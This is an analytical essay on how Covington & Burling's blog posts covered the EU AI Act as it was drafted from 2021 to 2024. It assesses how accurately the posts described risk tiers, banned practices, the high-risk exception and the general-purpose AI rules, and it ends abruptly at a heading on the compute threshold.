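# Covington &amp; Burling's Blog Commentary on the Making of the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

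## The blog, its authors and the legislative steps they followed

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in the summer of 2024. The Act bans a handful of AI uses, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, requires transparency about some others, and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. The text went through three years of redrafting, and several law firms published summaries of the redrafts for business readers. Covington & Burling's summaries run from May 2021, a month after the proposal, to July 2024, five days after the law's publication.

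### The firm and its writers

Covington & Burling has its head office in Washington and technology lawyers in London and Brussels. It advises large technology companies on regulation, and the Act was part of that work well before it became law. In a November 2022 handout, Covington (2022) said it was already working with clients as the proposal moved through the legislature.

Covington lists fourteen blogs, each for a field of law or a region. Inside Global Tech covers technology. In the blog's one-sentence statement of purpose, Covington calls an understanding of technology law and policy "critical to all businesses", whether they develop the technology or only use it. The foot of the page has the label "Attorney Advertising", which New York's professional rules require on lawyers' marketing. The label helps explain why the posts are free and brief, and why nearly all of them end with an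 offer of help, but it is no reason to distrust what the lawyers wrote.

The AI Act series ran on two of the firm's blogs. Inside Privacy, which covers data protection and cybersecurity, carried at least seven of the ten main posts, and Inside Global Tech carried at least four. The counts overlap because the firm put the February 2024 post on both blogs with the same wording. The credits differ, however. The Inside Global Tech copy has notes on four authors, while Covington's *EU AI Act* (2024), the Inside Privacy copy, has notes on three and leaves out Madelaine Harrington. The series is therefore easier to find by title than by blog.

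Six lawyers wrote most of the commentary. The author notes credit Lisa Peets and Marty Hansen with eight of the ten posts each. Peets co-chairs the firm's Technology and Communications Regulation practice, sits on its management committee and splits the week between London and Brussels; the firm's note on Peets mentions "legislative advocacy" alongside compliance work. Hansen has more than twenty years' experience with internet, software and life-sciences companies. Marianna Drake, who advises multinationals on privacy and AI rules, is credited with seven posts. Harrington, an associate in the technology and media group, is credited with four and took the lead in 2024. Sam Jungyun Choi, an associate in Brussels, is credited with three, and Dan Cooper, co-chair of the privacy and cybersecurity practice, with two.

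The October 2023 essay is the only piece that none of the six signed. Its authors are Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden; Cecilia Malmström, a former EU trade commissioner; and Bart Szewczyk, a former adviser at the US State Department. Bildt and Malmström are not lawyers.

### The steps to a law, and what there was to read at each

The Act went through the EU's "ordinary" legislative procedure, in which the Commission drafts a law and the elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of member states' ministers, each work out amendments. Both must then adopt the same text. At most points in the process there are several drafts of different standing rather than a single current version, so the reliability of a law firm's summary depends on the draft it describes.

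The Commission took the first legislative step on 21 April 2021, when it published its proposal, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the file, *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. The proposal was a complete official document of 85 articles and nine annexes. In its first post, in May, Covington went through the document from the definition of AI to the fines, with article numbers in the headings. No later post in the series covers as much of the law.

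The Council then worked out its position. Member states take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months, and the presiding country circulates compromise texts until enough governments agree. Slovenia published one on 29 November 2021, according to *EU Council Publishes Changes to Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal*, a post by another law firm, Sidley. France took over the presidency and circulated further amendments on 13 January 2022. Covington's *EMEA AI Legislative and Regulatory Roundup 2021 and Forecast 2022* (2022) summarised both in a survey of the wider region. Both drafts were partial, as Slovenia had concentrated on which systems count as high-risk and France on what such systems must do.

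That roundup also wrongly lists a Council of Europe recommendation under a heading on EU recommendations and describes it as addressed to EU member states. The Council of Europe is a separate human-rights organisation with many members outside the EU, and it has no part in making EU law. The similar names make this an easy mistake, but it could mislead readers who are new to the EU institutions.

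The Council adopted its "general approach", its agreed negotiating position, on 6 December 2022. The Council of the EU (2022) called the result a "delicate balance" in its press release. In February 2023, Covington's *EU AI Policy and Regulation* (2023) compared the general approach point by point with the Commission's proposal.

Parliament took longer. Its committees for the internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE) shared the file and agreed their text on 11 May 2023. The European Parliament's *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023), written shortly before the plenary vote, explains that the full Parliament votes on the committees' joint report to settle its position for talks with the Council. The plenary adopted that position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate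 on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

Covington published twice before that vote, using very different source material. Covington's *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act* (2023), published in late March, was based on drafts of 16 January, 15 February and 3 March, plus reports in the trade press. The lawyers marked most of their quotations with the date of the draft, which was good practice, since the oldest was ten weeks old by then. Their wording around the quotations was less careful. They wrote that "the European Parliament has" changed or excluded things when Parliament as a body had decided nothing. They also described the amendments as coming out of Parliament's negotiations with the Council, although their own opening paragraph said those talks would start in April at the earliest. The one item they took from the trade press, that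 Parliament was about to drop the words "machine-based" from the definition of an AI system, did not come true, and the words remain in the final Act.

By May the lawyers could work from a firmer source, the committees' agreed text. Covington's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) cites it down to the sub-paragraph, so a reader could quickly check each claim. The lawyers also made clear that the plenary had not yet voted.

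Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated a single text in closed talks known as the trilogue. During these talks, Bildt, Malmström and Szewczyk (2023) wrote a policy essay in *Spotlight Series on Global AI Policy*, drawing on the institutions' known positions and on public remarks by politicians and executives. The essay does not cite the draft Act by article. They correctly expected the talks to finish within a couple of months.

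Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks in the fifth trilogue. Some accounts, including NYU's *EU to Adopt Sweeping Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), give the date as 8 December; the session ended late that night. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* explains that, contrary to common practice, the negotiators had agreed on principles and left the wording to technical staff.

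Covington's lawyers had only three press releases and a Commission question-and-answer page to work from when they wrote *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). They warned that the Act's text was "not yet publicly available", described only what legislators "appear to have agreed upon", and named the press release or Q&A behind each point. The post is the most candid in the series about its own limits, but it could be no more exact than its sources.

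White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* (2024) describes the leak on 22 January of an 892-page table comparing the institutions' versions, followed by a 258-page consolidated text. On 2 February Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, endorsed the final compromise. Coreper clears texts before ministers vote, so governments were unlikely to reopen the deal after that. Parliament's two committees approved the same text on 13 February. Covington's *EU AI Act* (2024) came out on 26 February, five weeks after the leak. Other firms published sooner, but Covington's summary rests on a text that both Coreper and the committees had approved.

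The full Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions. Parliament's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, presented the vote as approval of a "landmark law", but the Act was not yet law. Two days later Harrington and four colleagues set out the remaining steps. Lawyer-linguists, the EU staff who check legal texts across languages, had to correct errors and numbering, the Council had to give its formal approval, and the EU had to publish the Act in its Official Journal.

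The numbering in the older posts can differ from that in the published Act. The list of product-safety laws that can make an AI system high-risk is Annex II in the February 2024 post but Annex I in the published Act.

The Council adopted the Act on 21 May 2024. The Act is dated 13 June, as its full title in National Law Review's *AI Act Published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2024) shows, and was published on 12 July. It entered into force on 1 August, the date given in White & Case's *Long awaited EU AI Act becomes law after publication* (2024). Harrington and Hansen (2024) wrote a short post on the publication, mostly about when the duties would start to apply.

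| Post | Where it appeared | Step in the procedure | What the authors worked from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2021 | Inside Global Tech | Commission proposal, 21 April 2021 | The published proposal |
| 18 February 2022 | Inside Global Tech | Council still drafting | Slovenian partial text, French amendments |
| 2 February 2023 | Inside Privacy | Council general approach, 6 December 2022 | The Council's adopted text |
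| 28 March 2023 | Inside Privacy | Parliament still drafting | Three dated drafts, trade press |
| 24 May 2023 | Inside Privacy, Global Policy Watch | Committee agreement, 11 May 2023; plenary position followed on 14 June | The committees' text |
| 4 October 2023 | Inside Global Tech | Trilogue under way | Known positions, public statements |
| 15 December 2023 | Inside Privacy | Trilogue deal, 9 December 2023 | Press releases and a Q&A |
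| 26 February 2024 | Inside Global Tech, Inside Privacy | Coreper endorsement, 2 February 2024 | The approved compromise text |
| 15 March 2024 | Inside Privacy | Plenary vote, 13 March 2024 | The vote and the adopted text |
| None | None | Council adoption, 21 May 2024 | None |
| 17 July 2024 | Inside Privacy | Publication, 12 July 2024 | The published Act |

Some of these dates come from outside the posts. Bildt and colleagues ended their essay with a list of earlier articles and their dates, which includes the May 2021 post and the first three posts of 2023. The date of the March 2024 post comes from a republished copy, Covington (2024).

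The firm also wrote about related matters outside the Act's text. Covington's page of posts by Peets includes one on the Commission's January 2024 package for AI start-ups and its new AI Office, and one from May 2024 on the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for companies to follow parts of the Act early.

The lawyers were usually too optimistic about the legislative calendar. In February 2023 they reported an expectation that Parliament would settle its position by March, but it did so in June. In March they expected the Act to be adopted before the end of the year, but by then there was only a political deal, reached in December, with the votes still to come. A year later they expected the Council's approval in April, a month too early. They erred in the other direction once, expecting the 2024 plenary vote in April when it took place in March. They seem mostly to have repeated the institutions'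 own timetables, which tend to slip.

### The usual form, and what others did with it

A typical post opens with a paragraph on the Act's progress, describes the changes under short headings or bullet points, and closes with a stock line that the firm's lawyers "regularly advise the world's top technology companies". The first post is well over a thousand words long, and the March 2024 post is under four hundred. For background, the lawyers link to their earlier posts instead of explaining the law again, so someone who reads only one post may miss what stayed the same.

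The posts of May 2021, February 2022 and May 2023 contain many article numbers. The February 2023 comparison of the Council's text with the Commission's contains none, though both texts were public, so anyone who wants to check it has to search for the provisions.

Other sites republished the posts, sometimes with changes. LexBlog, which supplies the blogs' platform, keeps its own copies, and its copy of the May 2023 post lists three authors, Drake, Peets and Topol (2023). Allan Topol is an environmental litigator and thriller writer in the firm's Washington office. Inside Privacy credits only Drake and Peets, and the extra name may well be a mistake.

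Competition Policy International, a publisher of antitrust news, reworded the same post but kept the byline Drake and Peets (2023). Covington's version quotes Parliament's definition of a foundation model as a model "trained on broad data at scale". The rewritten version changes this to "extensively trained on broad data" without quotation marks, but keeps the article number, as though the words were Parliament's. It changes the committees' "final text" to "the final version of the proposed AI Act", which is wrong because the trilogue had not started. A duty to deal with risks before and throughout development becomes a duty to do so during development. The rewritten version also ends before reaching the rules on generative AI mentioned in its title. Because of these differences, the Inside Privacy copy is the one to quote.

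## How the posts explained risk tiers and banned practices

The Act's duties get heavier as the possible harm from an AI system grows. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web page on the law, lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. Covington's May 2021 post described the banned practices, the high-risk systems and the transparency duties, but left readers to infer that most other software would carry no new duties. A sentence saying so would have helped business readers. None of the post's headings covers Article 69 of the proposal, on voluntary codes of conduct for systems that were not high-risk.

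### High-risk systems and the duties of providers

Covington's lawyers explained that a system could be high-risk in two ways. It could be a product that EU safety law already covered, such as a machine, toy, lift or medical device, or a safety component of one. It could also have a use listed in Annex III, which names sensitive uses in areas such as education and biometric identification. The Commission could add uses to Annex III, but only within its existing areas and only if they posed at least as much risk as the uses already listed.

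The lawyers made the product route look wider than it was. Under both the proposal and the final wording in the European Commission's *Article 6*, the AI is high-risk only if the product must also go through a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body before sale. The 2021 post and the February 2024 post on Inside Global Tech (2024) leave out this condition, which the firm's lawyers stated two years later on Inside Privacy (2026). The 2021 post also lists cars, aircraft and marine equipment among the high-risk products without mentioning that the proposal left them almost entirely to their own sectors' laws. That is still the case, and a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describes such systems as "for most purposes, not directly subject" to it.

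Most high-risk duties fell on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Before sale, the provider had to set up risk and quality management, use training and test data that met quality criteria, write technical documentation and give users specific information. The system had to keep records, allow human oversight and be suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. The provider then had to complete a conformity assessment, either by itself or through an outside body, depending on the system. Finally, it had to sign an EU declaration of conformity, add the CE mark used on other European products and, for some systems, make an entry in a public database.

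After sale, the provider had to monitor the system and correct, withdraw or recall it if it broke the rules. It also had to report serious incidents and malfunctions to the national authority and keep certain documents for ten years. The final Act keeps nearly all of these duties described in the 2021 post. Covington's lawyers also warned that a customer could become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, changing the system's purpose or substantially modifying it. Users, whom the final Act calls deployers, otherwise had lighter duties. They had to follow the instructions, monitor the system for problems, and stop using it and tell the supplier if certain risks or malfunctions appeared.

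The 2021 post presents the transparency duties as rules for systems that are not high-risk, which is slightly wrong because one system can fall under both sets of rules. Emotion recognition, for example, is listed as high-risk in Annex III of the final Act, and the deployer must also tell people about it. The proposal's other transparency duties were to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot, and when images, audio or video were artificial. The lawyers' February 2024 list on Inside Global Tech adds machine-readable labels and a disclosure rule for some AI-written text on matters of public interest, but it leaves out the chatbot rule, which the final Act keeps.

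### What counted as AI

All these duties depend on whether a product is an "AI system". The Commission's definition covered software made with any technique listed in Annex I of the proposal, including machine learning (in which software learns patterns from data), logic-based methods, statistics, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation. Covington's lawyers warned that "a wide range of technologies could fall within scope". Their warning was reasonable, since companies had used some of these methods for decades without thinking of them as AI. A plain statistical model for scoring borrowers would have met the definition, and because Annex III listed credit scoring, the model's supplier would have taken on the full set of provider duties. The Commission could also update the definition later without a new law.

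The lawyers also worried about the proposal's territorial scope. It covered any system whose output was used in the EU, and a supplier might not know or be able to control where its customers used the results. They did not mention the main limit on the problem, which is that a broad definition places little burden on a company whose systems are neither high-risk nor subject to the transparency rules.

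The Council narrowed the definition of AI in December 2022. Lawyers writing on Inside Privacy (2023) explained that it kept machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches but cut statistical and optimisation methods, to separate AI from simpler software. Parliament's drafts, quoted in the March post on Inside Privacy (2023), listed no techniques. They followed the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in defining AI as a "machine-based system" that works with some degree of autonomy and produces output such as predictions or decisions. This wording can cover new techniques without an amendment, but it gives companies less to check their software against. Parliament also wanted to cover foreign suppliers only where they intended the output for use in the EU, which would have eased the territorial problem.

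The final definition follows Parliament's approach and adds that the system must infer from its input how to produce its output. A recital excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Article 2 still refers to output that "is used" in the EU, although a recital refers to intended use, so the territorial concern from 2021 remains. The February 2024 post on Inside Global Tech covers neither point. After the Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025, Covington summarised them in a separate article.

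### The banned practices

The introduction to the 2021 post refers to three prohibited practices, but the body describes four, as in the proposal. Covington's lawyers probably counted two of them as one, since a single sentence covers both subliminal manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable groups such as children. Both bans applied only where physical or psychological harm was likely. The other two covered social scoring by public authorities and police use of real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places. The ban on police use had exceptions, including searches for crime victims.

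The Council's changes made the bans matter more to companies. In February 2022, the lawyers reported on Inside Global Tech that Slovenia's draft extended the social-scoring ban to private actors and no longer limited it to scores of "trustworthiness". The same draft would have restricted police use of all biometric identification in public places, not only remote systems. A year later, they reported on Inside Privacy that the Council had kept the extension to private actors and had also protected people whose social or economic situation made them vulnerable. Both changes are in the final Act. The wider biometric rule was gone by the second post, which again describes a ban on "remote" systems but doesn't mention the reversal.

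Parliament's drafts added predictive policing and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases to the list of banned practices. The March 2023 post on Inside Privacy quotes both additions at length. The draft ban on predictive policing covered predictions about groups as well as individuals, including those that drew on location or past criminal behaviour. The final Act bans a prediction about a person only if it rests solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. A company selling to the police would therefore misjudge the scope of the ban if it relied on the 2023 post, though the lawyers had made clear that they were quoting a draft.

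In December 2023 Covington gave four examples of bans, taken from Parliament's press release: face scraping, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition in workplaces and education, and social scoring. Two of the descriptions are too loose. The post refers to biometric categorisation "that uses sensitive characteristics", but the final ban is on using biometric data to deduce such characteristics, such as religion or sexual orientation. The entry on social scoring omits a condition that the 2021 post had included, that the score lead to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. Without that condition, an ordinary customer-rating scheme could look illegal.

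The lawyers had the approved text by February 2024, but that month's post on Inside Global Tech gives only the date on which the bans would start. As a result, the 2021–2024 posts never explained the bans on biometric categorisation and on emotion recognition in workplaces and education, two of the eight in the adopted Act, beyond a few words on each in the December list. They left out, for example, that the Act allows emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons, which an employer would have wanted to know. For predictive policing and face scraping, readers had only the drafts, plus one more line on scraping in December.

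The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. The European Commission published guidelines on them that month, and Covington wrote a separate article about the guidelines. The Commission now counts nine banned practices, because a 2026 amendment added AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

### The exception to high-risk status

Under the 2021 proposal, any system with a use listed in Annex III was automatically high-risk, however small its part in a decision. The Council then added a filter that exempted a system only if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision or action. The February 2023 post on Inside Privacy says the filter was meant to leave out systems unlikely to cause "serious fundamental rights violations or other significant risks", but doesn't explain how it worked.

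Parliament's drafts made an Annex III system high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm, as the March 2023 post on Inside Privacy reported. Parliament's June position also required a provider who relied on this test to notify a national regulator, which had three months to object. The March post does not mention this requirement. The requirement would have been a real check on companies, but negotiators dropped it in the trilogue.

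The final Act lets the provider decide, within limits, whether an Annex III system is high-risk. The lawyers wrote on Inside Global Tech in February 2024 that if such a system did "not pose a significant risk of harm", a provider "can document this and on that basis exclude the system". They correctly added that national market surveillance authorities could review the decision and that a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the rules would face fines.

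That leaves out most of the rule. According to the text of Article 6(3) and (4) on the European Commission's site, the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
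- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. The provider of an exempted system must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, and must also register the system. The post mentions only the documentation. The compromise text that the lawyers were summarising already contained the conditions, the profiling rule and the registration duty, so the timing of the post does not excuse the omissions.

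The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take a strict view of the exception. They treat the four conditions as exhaustive, with no separate test of whether a system is risky, so a provider cannot exempt its product just by writing a memo arguing that it is harmless. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for may qualify, but software that scores or ranks them probably does not. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself exempt a system, and a provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting one decision-making system into modules that each perform a minor task.

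The draft also explains profiling, a term the Act takes from EU data protection law. It means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. Predicting people's behaviour from data such as age or height is profiling, but sorting them by such data may not be. The European Commission's example of a system that cannot use the exception is a police tool that scores a person's risk of domestic violence.

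Covington's Inside Privacy post on the draft guidelines lists all four conditions, the profiling rule and the registration duty, filling the gap left in 2024. But it presents the conditions and the profiling rule as the Commission's view of the exception, though both are in Article 6 itself. This matters because the Article is binding and the guidelines will not be.

The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. It extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy.

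### A tool that prices health insurance

An insurer might use software to set an applicant's premium based on age, medical history and habits. The legal treatment of such software changed several times as the Act moved through the EU institutions.

| Text | Was the tool in Annex III? | Possible exemption | What Covington's post told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No | Not needed | Nothing on insurance |
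| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | Yes, as insurance premium setting | None | Two other additions to Annex III, but not insurance |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | Yes, under life and health insurance | Output "purely accessory" to the decision | The filter, but not insurance |
| Parliament's drafts, early 2023 | Unclear, as the entry was about eligibility | No significant risk | The insurance entry and the risk test |
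| Final Act, 2024 | Yes, as risk assessment and pricing | Four conditions, and never for profiling | Insurance pricing, and an exception without its limits |

The February 2023 omission is the hardest to defend. On Inside Privacy, the lawyers named the three law-enforcement uses that the Council had removed from Annex III, but not the two it had added, critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance. An insurer following the blog would have learned that its products were at issue only in late March, from the post on Parliament's drafts. The draft entry described there covered decisions on whether a person was eligible for health or life insurance, but it might not have covered software that set the price for someone the insurer had already accepted.

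The February 2024 post also mentions insurance pricing when discussing the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some deployers must complete before they use a high-risk system. The assessment covers who the system could harm and what the deployer will do about it. Inside Privacy reported that Parliament's drafts would have required one from every user of a high-risk system. In December 2023, Covington quoted the Commission's narrower but confusing list of those who must do one, which ended with "operators providing high-risk systems" and so seemed to include almost everyone.

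The post on Inside Global Tech clarified who must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance risk assessment and pricing. It also listed what the assessment must contain, including how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it may affect and how people will oversee it. The post left out the duty to send the results to the market surveillance authority but is otherwise a good summary.

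An insurer reading the same post would probably conclude, wrongly, that it could use the exception. The post makes clear that the insurer's pricing tool is in Annex III, but then seems to exempt any Annex III provider who documents that the risk is low. If the insurer had built the tool itself, it would be both provider and deployer, and would think that exempting the tool also freed it from the impact assessment. But the tool evaluates a person's health from personal data, which is profiling, so it is high-risk regardless of what the insurer documents. It would almost certainly fail the four conditions anyway, because setting the premium is the decision itself, not a preparatory or procedural step.

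A tool that priced whole groups from anonymous statistics might avoid the profiling rule. But the European Commission gives software that sets a premium for a risk group as an example of a high-risk system, and such software would have the same trouble with the four conditions. Adding a fraud-detection feature does not help either, because the Act exempts financial fraud detection from the entry on credit scoring but not from the entry on insurance. Software that only checks whether a claim is valid, or works out how much to pay, falls outside the insurance entry.

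An insurer that misread the post still has time to correct the mistake. The high-risk rules for Annex III uses start on 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

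## How the posts followed the rules for general-purpose AI

The Commission based its 2021 proposal on how AI is used, as Kutterer describes in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024). Whether software was high-risk depended on its "intended purpose", which the provider stated. That works for a tool that screens CVs, but not for a model that can translate a menu, summarise a contract or rank job applicants. The model's developer could honestly name none of the uses listed as high-risk, and so have no high-risk duties. A small firm that built a hiring tool on the model would then have to meet all of those duties, including ones about training data it had never seen.

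Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021), Covington's first post, does not mention general-purpose AI models. The omission is understandable, because the proposal had no term for them either and ChatGPT was still eighteen months away. The most relevant rule the post describes is that a customer who changed a high-risk system's purpose could take on the provider's duties, but this did not help with models that were not high-risk in the first place.

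### Out of the Act and back in

Slovenia's compromise text of November 2021 added an Article 52a that kept "general purpose AI systems" outside the Act. Covington's lawyers reported the change on Inside Global Tech in February 2022. They noted that the draft did not define the term, and they quoted the recital's examples, such as speech recognition and translation.

But the posts reported only half of the rule. Under the recital, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), a general purpose system had no intended purpose, so selling one should not "as such" trigger any duties. Slovenia explained the other half in its progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Any operator that gave such a system a purpose, and marketed it for that purpose, would count as its provider.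 A company that built an exam-marking tool on someone else's language software could have concluded from the posts that it was outside the Act, when it would have had all the provider's duties.

The exclusion of general-purpose AI lasted less than six months. In May 2022 France deleted Article 52a and added Articles 4a to 4c, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The new articles covered general purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" and required their providers to cooperate with companies further down the chain. Covington's main series had no post between February 2022 and February 2023, so for most of a year its latest account still treated these systems as excluded.

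The Council kept the French approach in its general approach of 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The lawyers explained on Inside Privacy that the Commission would consult, assess the likely impact and then decide which high-risk requirements should apply. It would set these out in an implementing act, a secondary rule that the Commission adopts under the supervision of member states. The post describes this process fairly, but says the implementing act would come into force 18 months after the AI Act's adoption. The Council's text instead gave the Commission 18 months from the AI Act's entry into force to adopt the implementing act.

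The post also omits two limits on the Council's plan, so a developer reading it would have thought that the requirements applied to every general purpose system. In its press release, the Council of the EU tied the requirements to cases where general purpose technology becomes part of a high-risk system. Providers could also avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, as long as they did so in good faith.

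### From high-risk systems to foundation models

By January 2023 ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users, and the journal article *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* describes similar systems gaining popularity at the same time. Parliament's negotiators were still writing their amendments. Under the drafts that Inside Privacy covered in March 2023, standalone general purpose systems would have had to meet some of the high-risk requirements, even if nobody had built them into a high-risk product. Annex III would also have listed systems for writing complex text, such as news articles or novels, that readers would take for human work. The entry exempted systems used only for text that a person reviewed and for which someone took legal or editorial responsibility.

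The lawyers listed general purpose AI last among the systems that Parliament was "classifying" as high-risk, but their description of the entry referred only to "some of the requirements". The difference matters to developers because full high-risk status also requires a conformity assessment and a CE mark. Parliament dropped the entry for text generators before its June vote, and none of the later posts mentioned this. That entry's exception for human review survived in the final Act's labelling rule for AI-written text on matters of public interest.

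In May 2023, Parliament's committees added Article 28b, which set duties for foundation models themselves, even before anyone built a product with them. Covington's lawyers, writing on Inside Privacy (2023), rightly called this "perhaps the most significant change" from the earlier drafts. Paragraph 2 covered all foundation models, and paragraph 4 added duties for those used to generate text, images, audio or video.

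| Paragraph of Article 28b | Duty of the provider | In the May 2023 post? | Result in the final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2)(a) | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks before and throughout development | Yes | Only for models with systemic risk |
| (2)(b) | Check data sources for suitability and bias | Yes | A description in the technical documentation |
| (2)(c) | Ensure appropriate performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity | Yes | Evaluation and cybersecurity, only for models with systemic risk |
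| (2)(d) | Meet sustainability standards | Yes | Energy use, in the technical documentation |
| (2)(e) | Write documentation and instructions for companies that build on the model | Yes | Kept, with an open-source exemption |
| (2)(f) | Run a quality management system | No | Dropped |
| (2)(g) | Register the model in an EU database | Yes | Dropped, though the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk |
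| (3) | Keep the documentation for ten years | No | Only for EU representatives of foreign providers |
| (4)(a) | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | No | Moved to the general transparency rules |
| (4)(b) | Build in safeguards against illegal content | No | Dropped as a separate duty |
| (4)(c) | Publish a summary of copyrighted training data | Yes | Widened to all training content and all GPAI models |

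This post gives the most exact account of general-purpose AI in the series, but it has gaps. The worst is the omission of (4)(b), which concerns preventing a model from producing illegal content. That is a much harder engineering task than publishing a summary of the model's training data, the only duty for generative AI that the lawyers described.

The lawyers also missed a change to the rules for open-source models, which anyone can use and modify. In March they had reported that open-source systems would be exempt until someone charged for them. By May, Article 28b covered foundation models even under free and open-source licences, so a developer that relied on the March post would have wrongly believed that its free foundation model was exempt.

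### The dispute of November 2023

The Council entered the trilogue with rules for general-purpose AI systems, and Parliament with rules for models. A model is the trained network, while a system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot. The Spanish presidency explained in a note to ambassadors, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), that the Council wanted to regulate systems through later implementing acts. Parliament wanted to regulate models directly in the law. Covington's posts reported both positions but never explained this difference.

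Spain suggested stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models only. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, France and Germany objected that the law should address the risks of AI systems, not the underlying models. The talks broke down on 9 November. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* describes a sudden reversal by Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from their national AI companies, and a meeting that Parliament's representatives reportedly ended two hours early.

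On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted a code of conduct for foundation models instead of rules in the Act. Verdict (2023) quotes their phrase, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", and their argument that the Act regulates the application of AI and not the technology. The argument had some force, since the whole proposal was based on how AI is used. It was weak on the hiring-tool problem, because a company that builds on a model cannot fix flaws in training that it did not do, and a code would give it little to enforce against the developer.

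The paper slowed the negotiations, although Verdict had expected it to speed them up. On 27 November another technical meeting ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Meyer (2023) wrote the same day in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the three countries had thrown the process "into disarray".

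Spain's note of 28 November contained a compromise much like the final law. All general-purpose models would have a few duties, and models with systemic risk would have more. Providers could follow a code of practice to show compliance. The three governments therefore got their codes, but as a way to meet binding rules rather than replace them. The December deal kept that arrangement.

Covington seems to have published nothing on the dispute. In October, Bildt and colleagues had listed the regulation of large language models among the open issues and quoted France's digital minister calling Parliament's text "too stringent". Inside Privacy's *From Washington to Brussels* (2023) compares the Act with a US executive order of 30 October. It repeats Parliament's definition of a foundation model without mentioning any opposition, though the post may have appeared before the breakdown. The only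 later reference in the series is a remark in February 2024 that "after much debate, it appears" the Act would regulate these models. Clients who relied on the blog in November would not have known that the EU's three largest economies were trying to remove the rules Covington had called the most significant change.

### The two-level result

The deal replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", as the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (2024) explains. Covington's lawyers switched terms too, but did not tell readers that the new rules came from Article 28b. In December 2023 they also put a paragraph about models under the heading "General-purpose AI systems".

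That post on Inside Privacy lists three duties for GPAI models: technical documentation, compliance with EU copyright law and a summary of training content. It mentions "models with systemic risks" only in a quotation about the new AI Office, and gives no duties for them. The Parliament press release it quotes did list the extra duties for these models, including model evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents.

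The February 2024 post on Inside Global Tech is much better. It gives four duties for all GPAI models, and they match Article 53(1) of the final Act:

- Keep technical documentation of the model, under point (a).
- Give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, under point (b).
- Adopt a policy to respect EU copyright law, under point (c).
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, under point (d).

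The copyright entry could have been more specific. The policy must above all identify and respect opt-outs, which rights holders use to refuse data mining of their work. A developer that read only "a policy to respect EU copyright law" might have written a general statement when it needed a web crawler that recognises opt-outs.

For models with systemic risk, the lawyers listed the duties in points (a), (b) and (d) of Article 55(1): evaluation, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave); risk assessment and mitigation; and cybersecurity. They left out point (c), the duty to report serious incidents, but the list is not wrong because they introduced it with "include". The post also omits Article 54, which requires most providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU. This omission is odd because the firm has so many American clients.

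### The compute threshold

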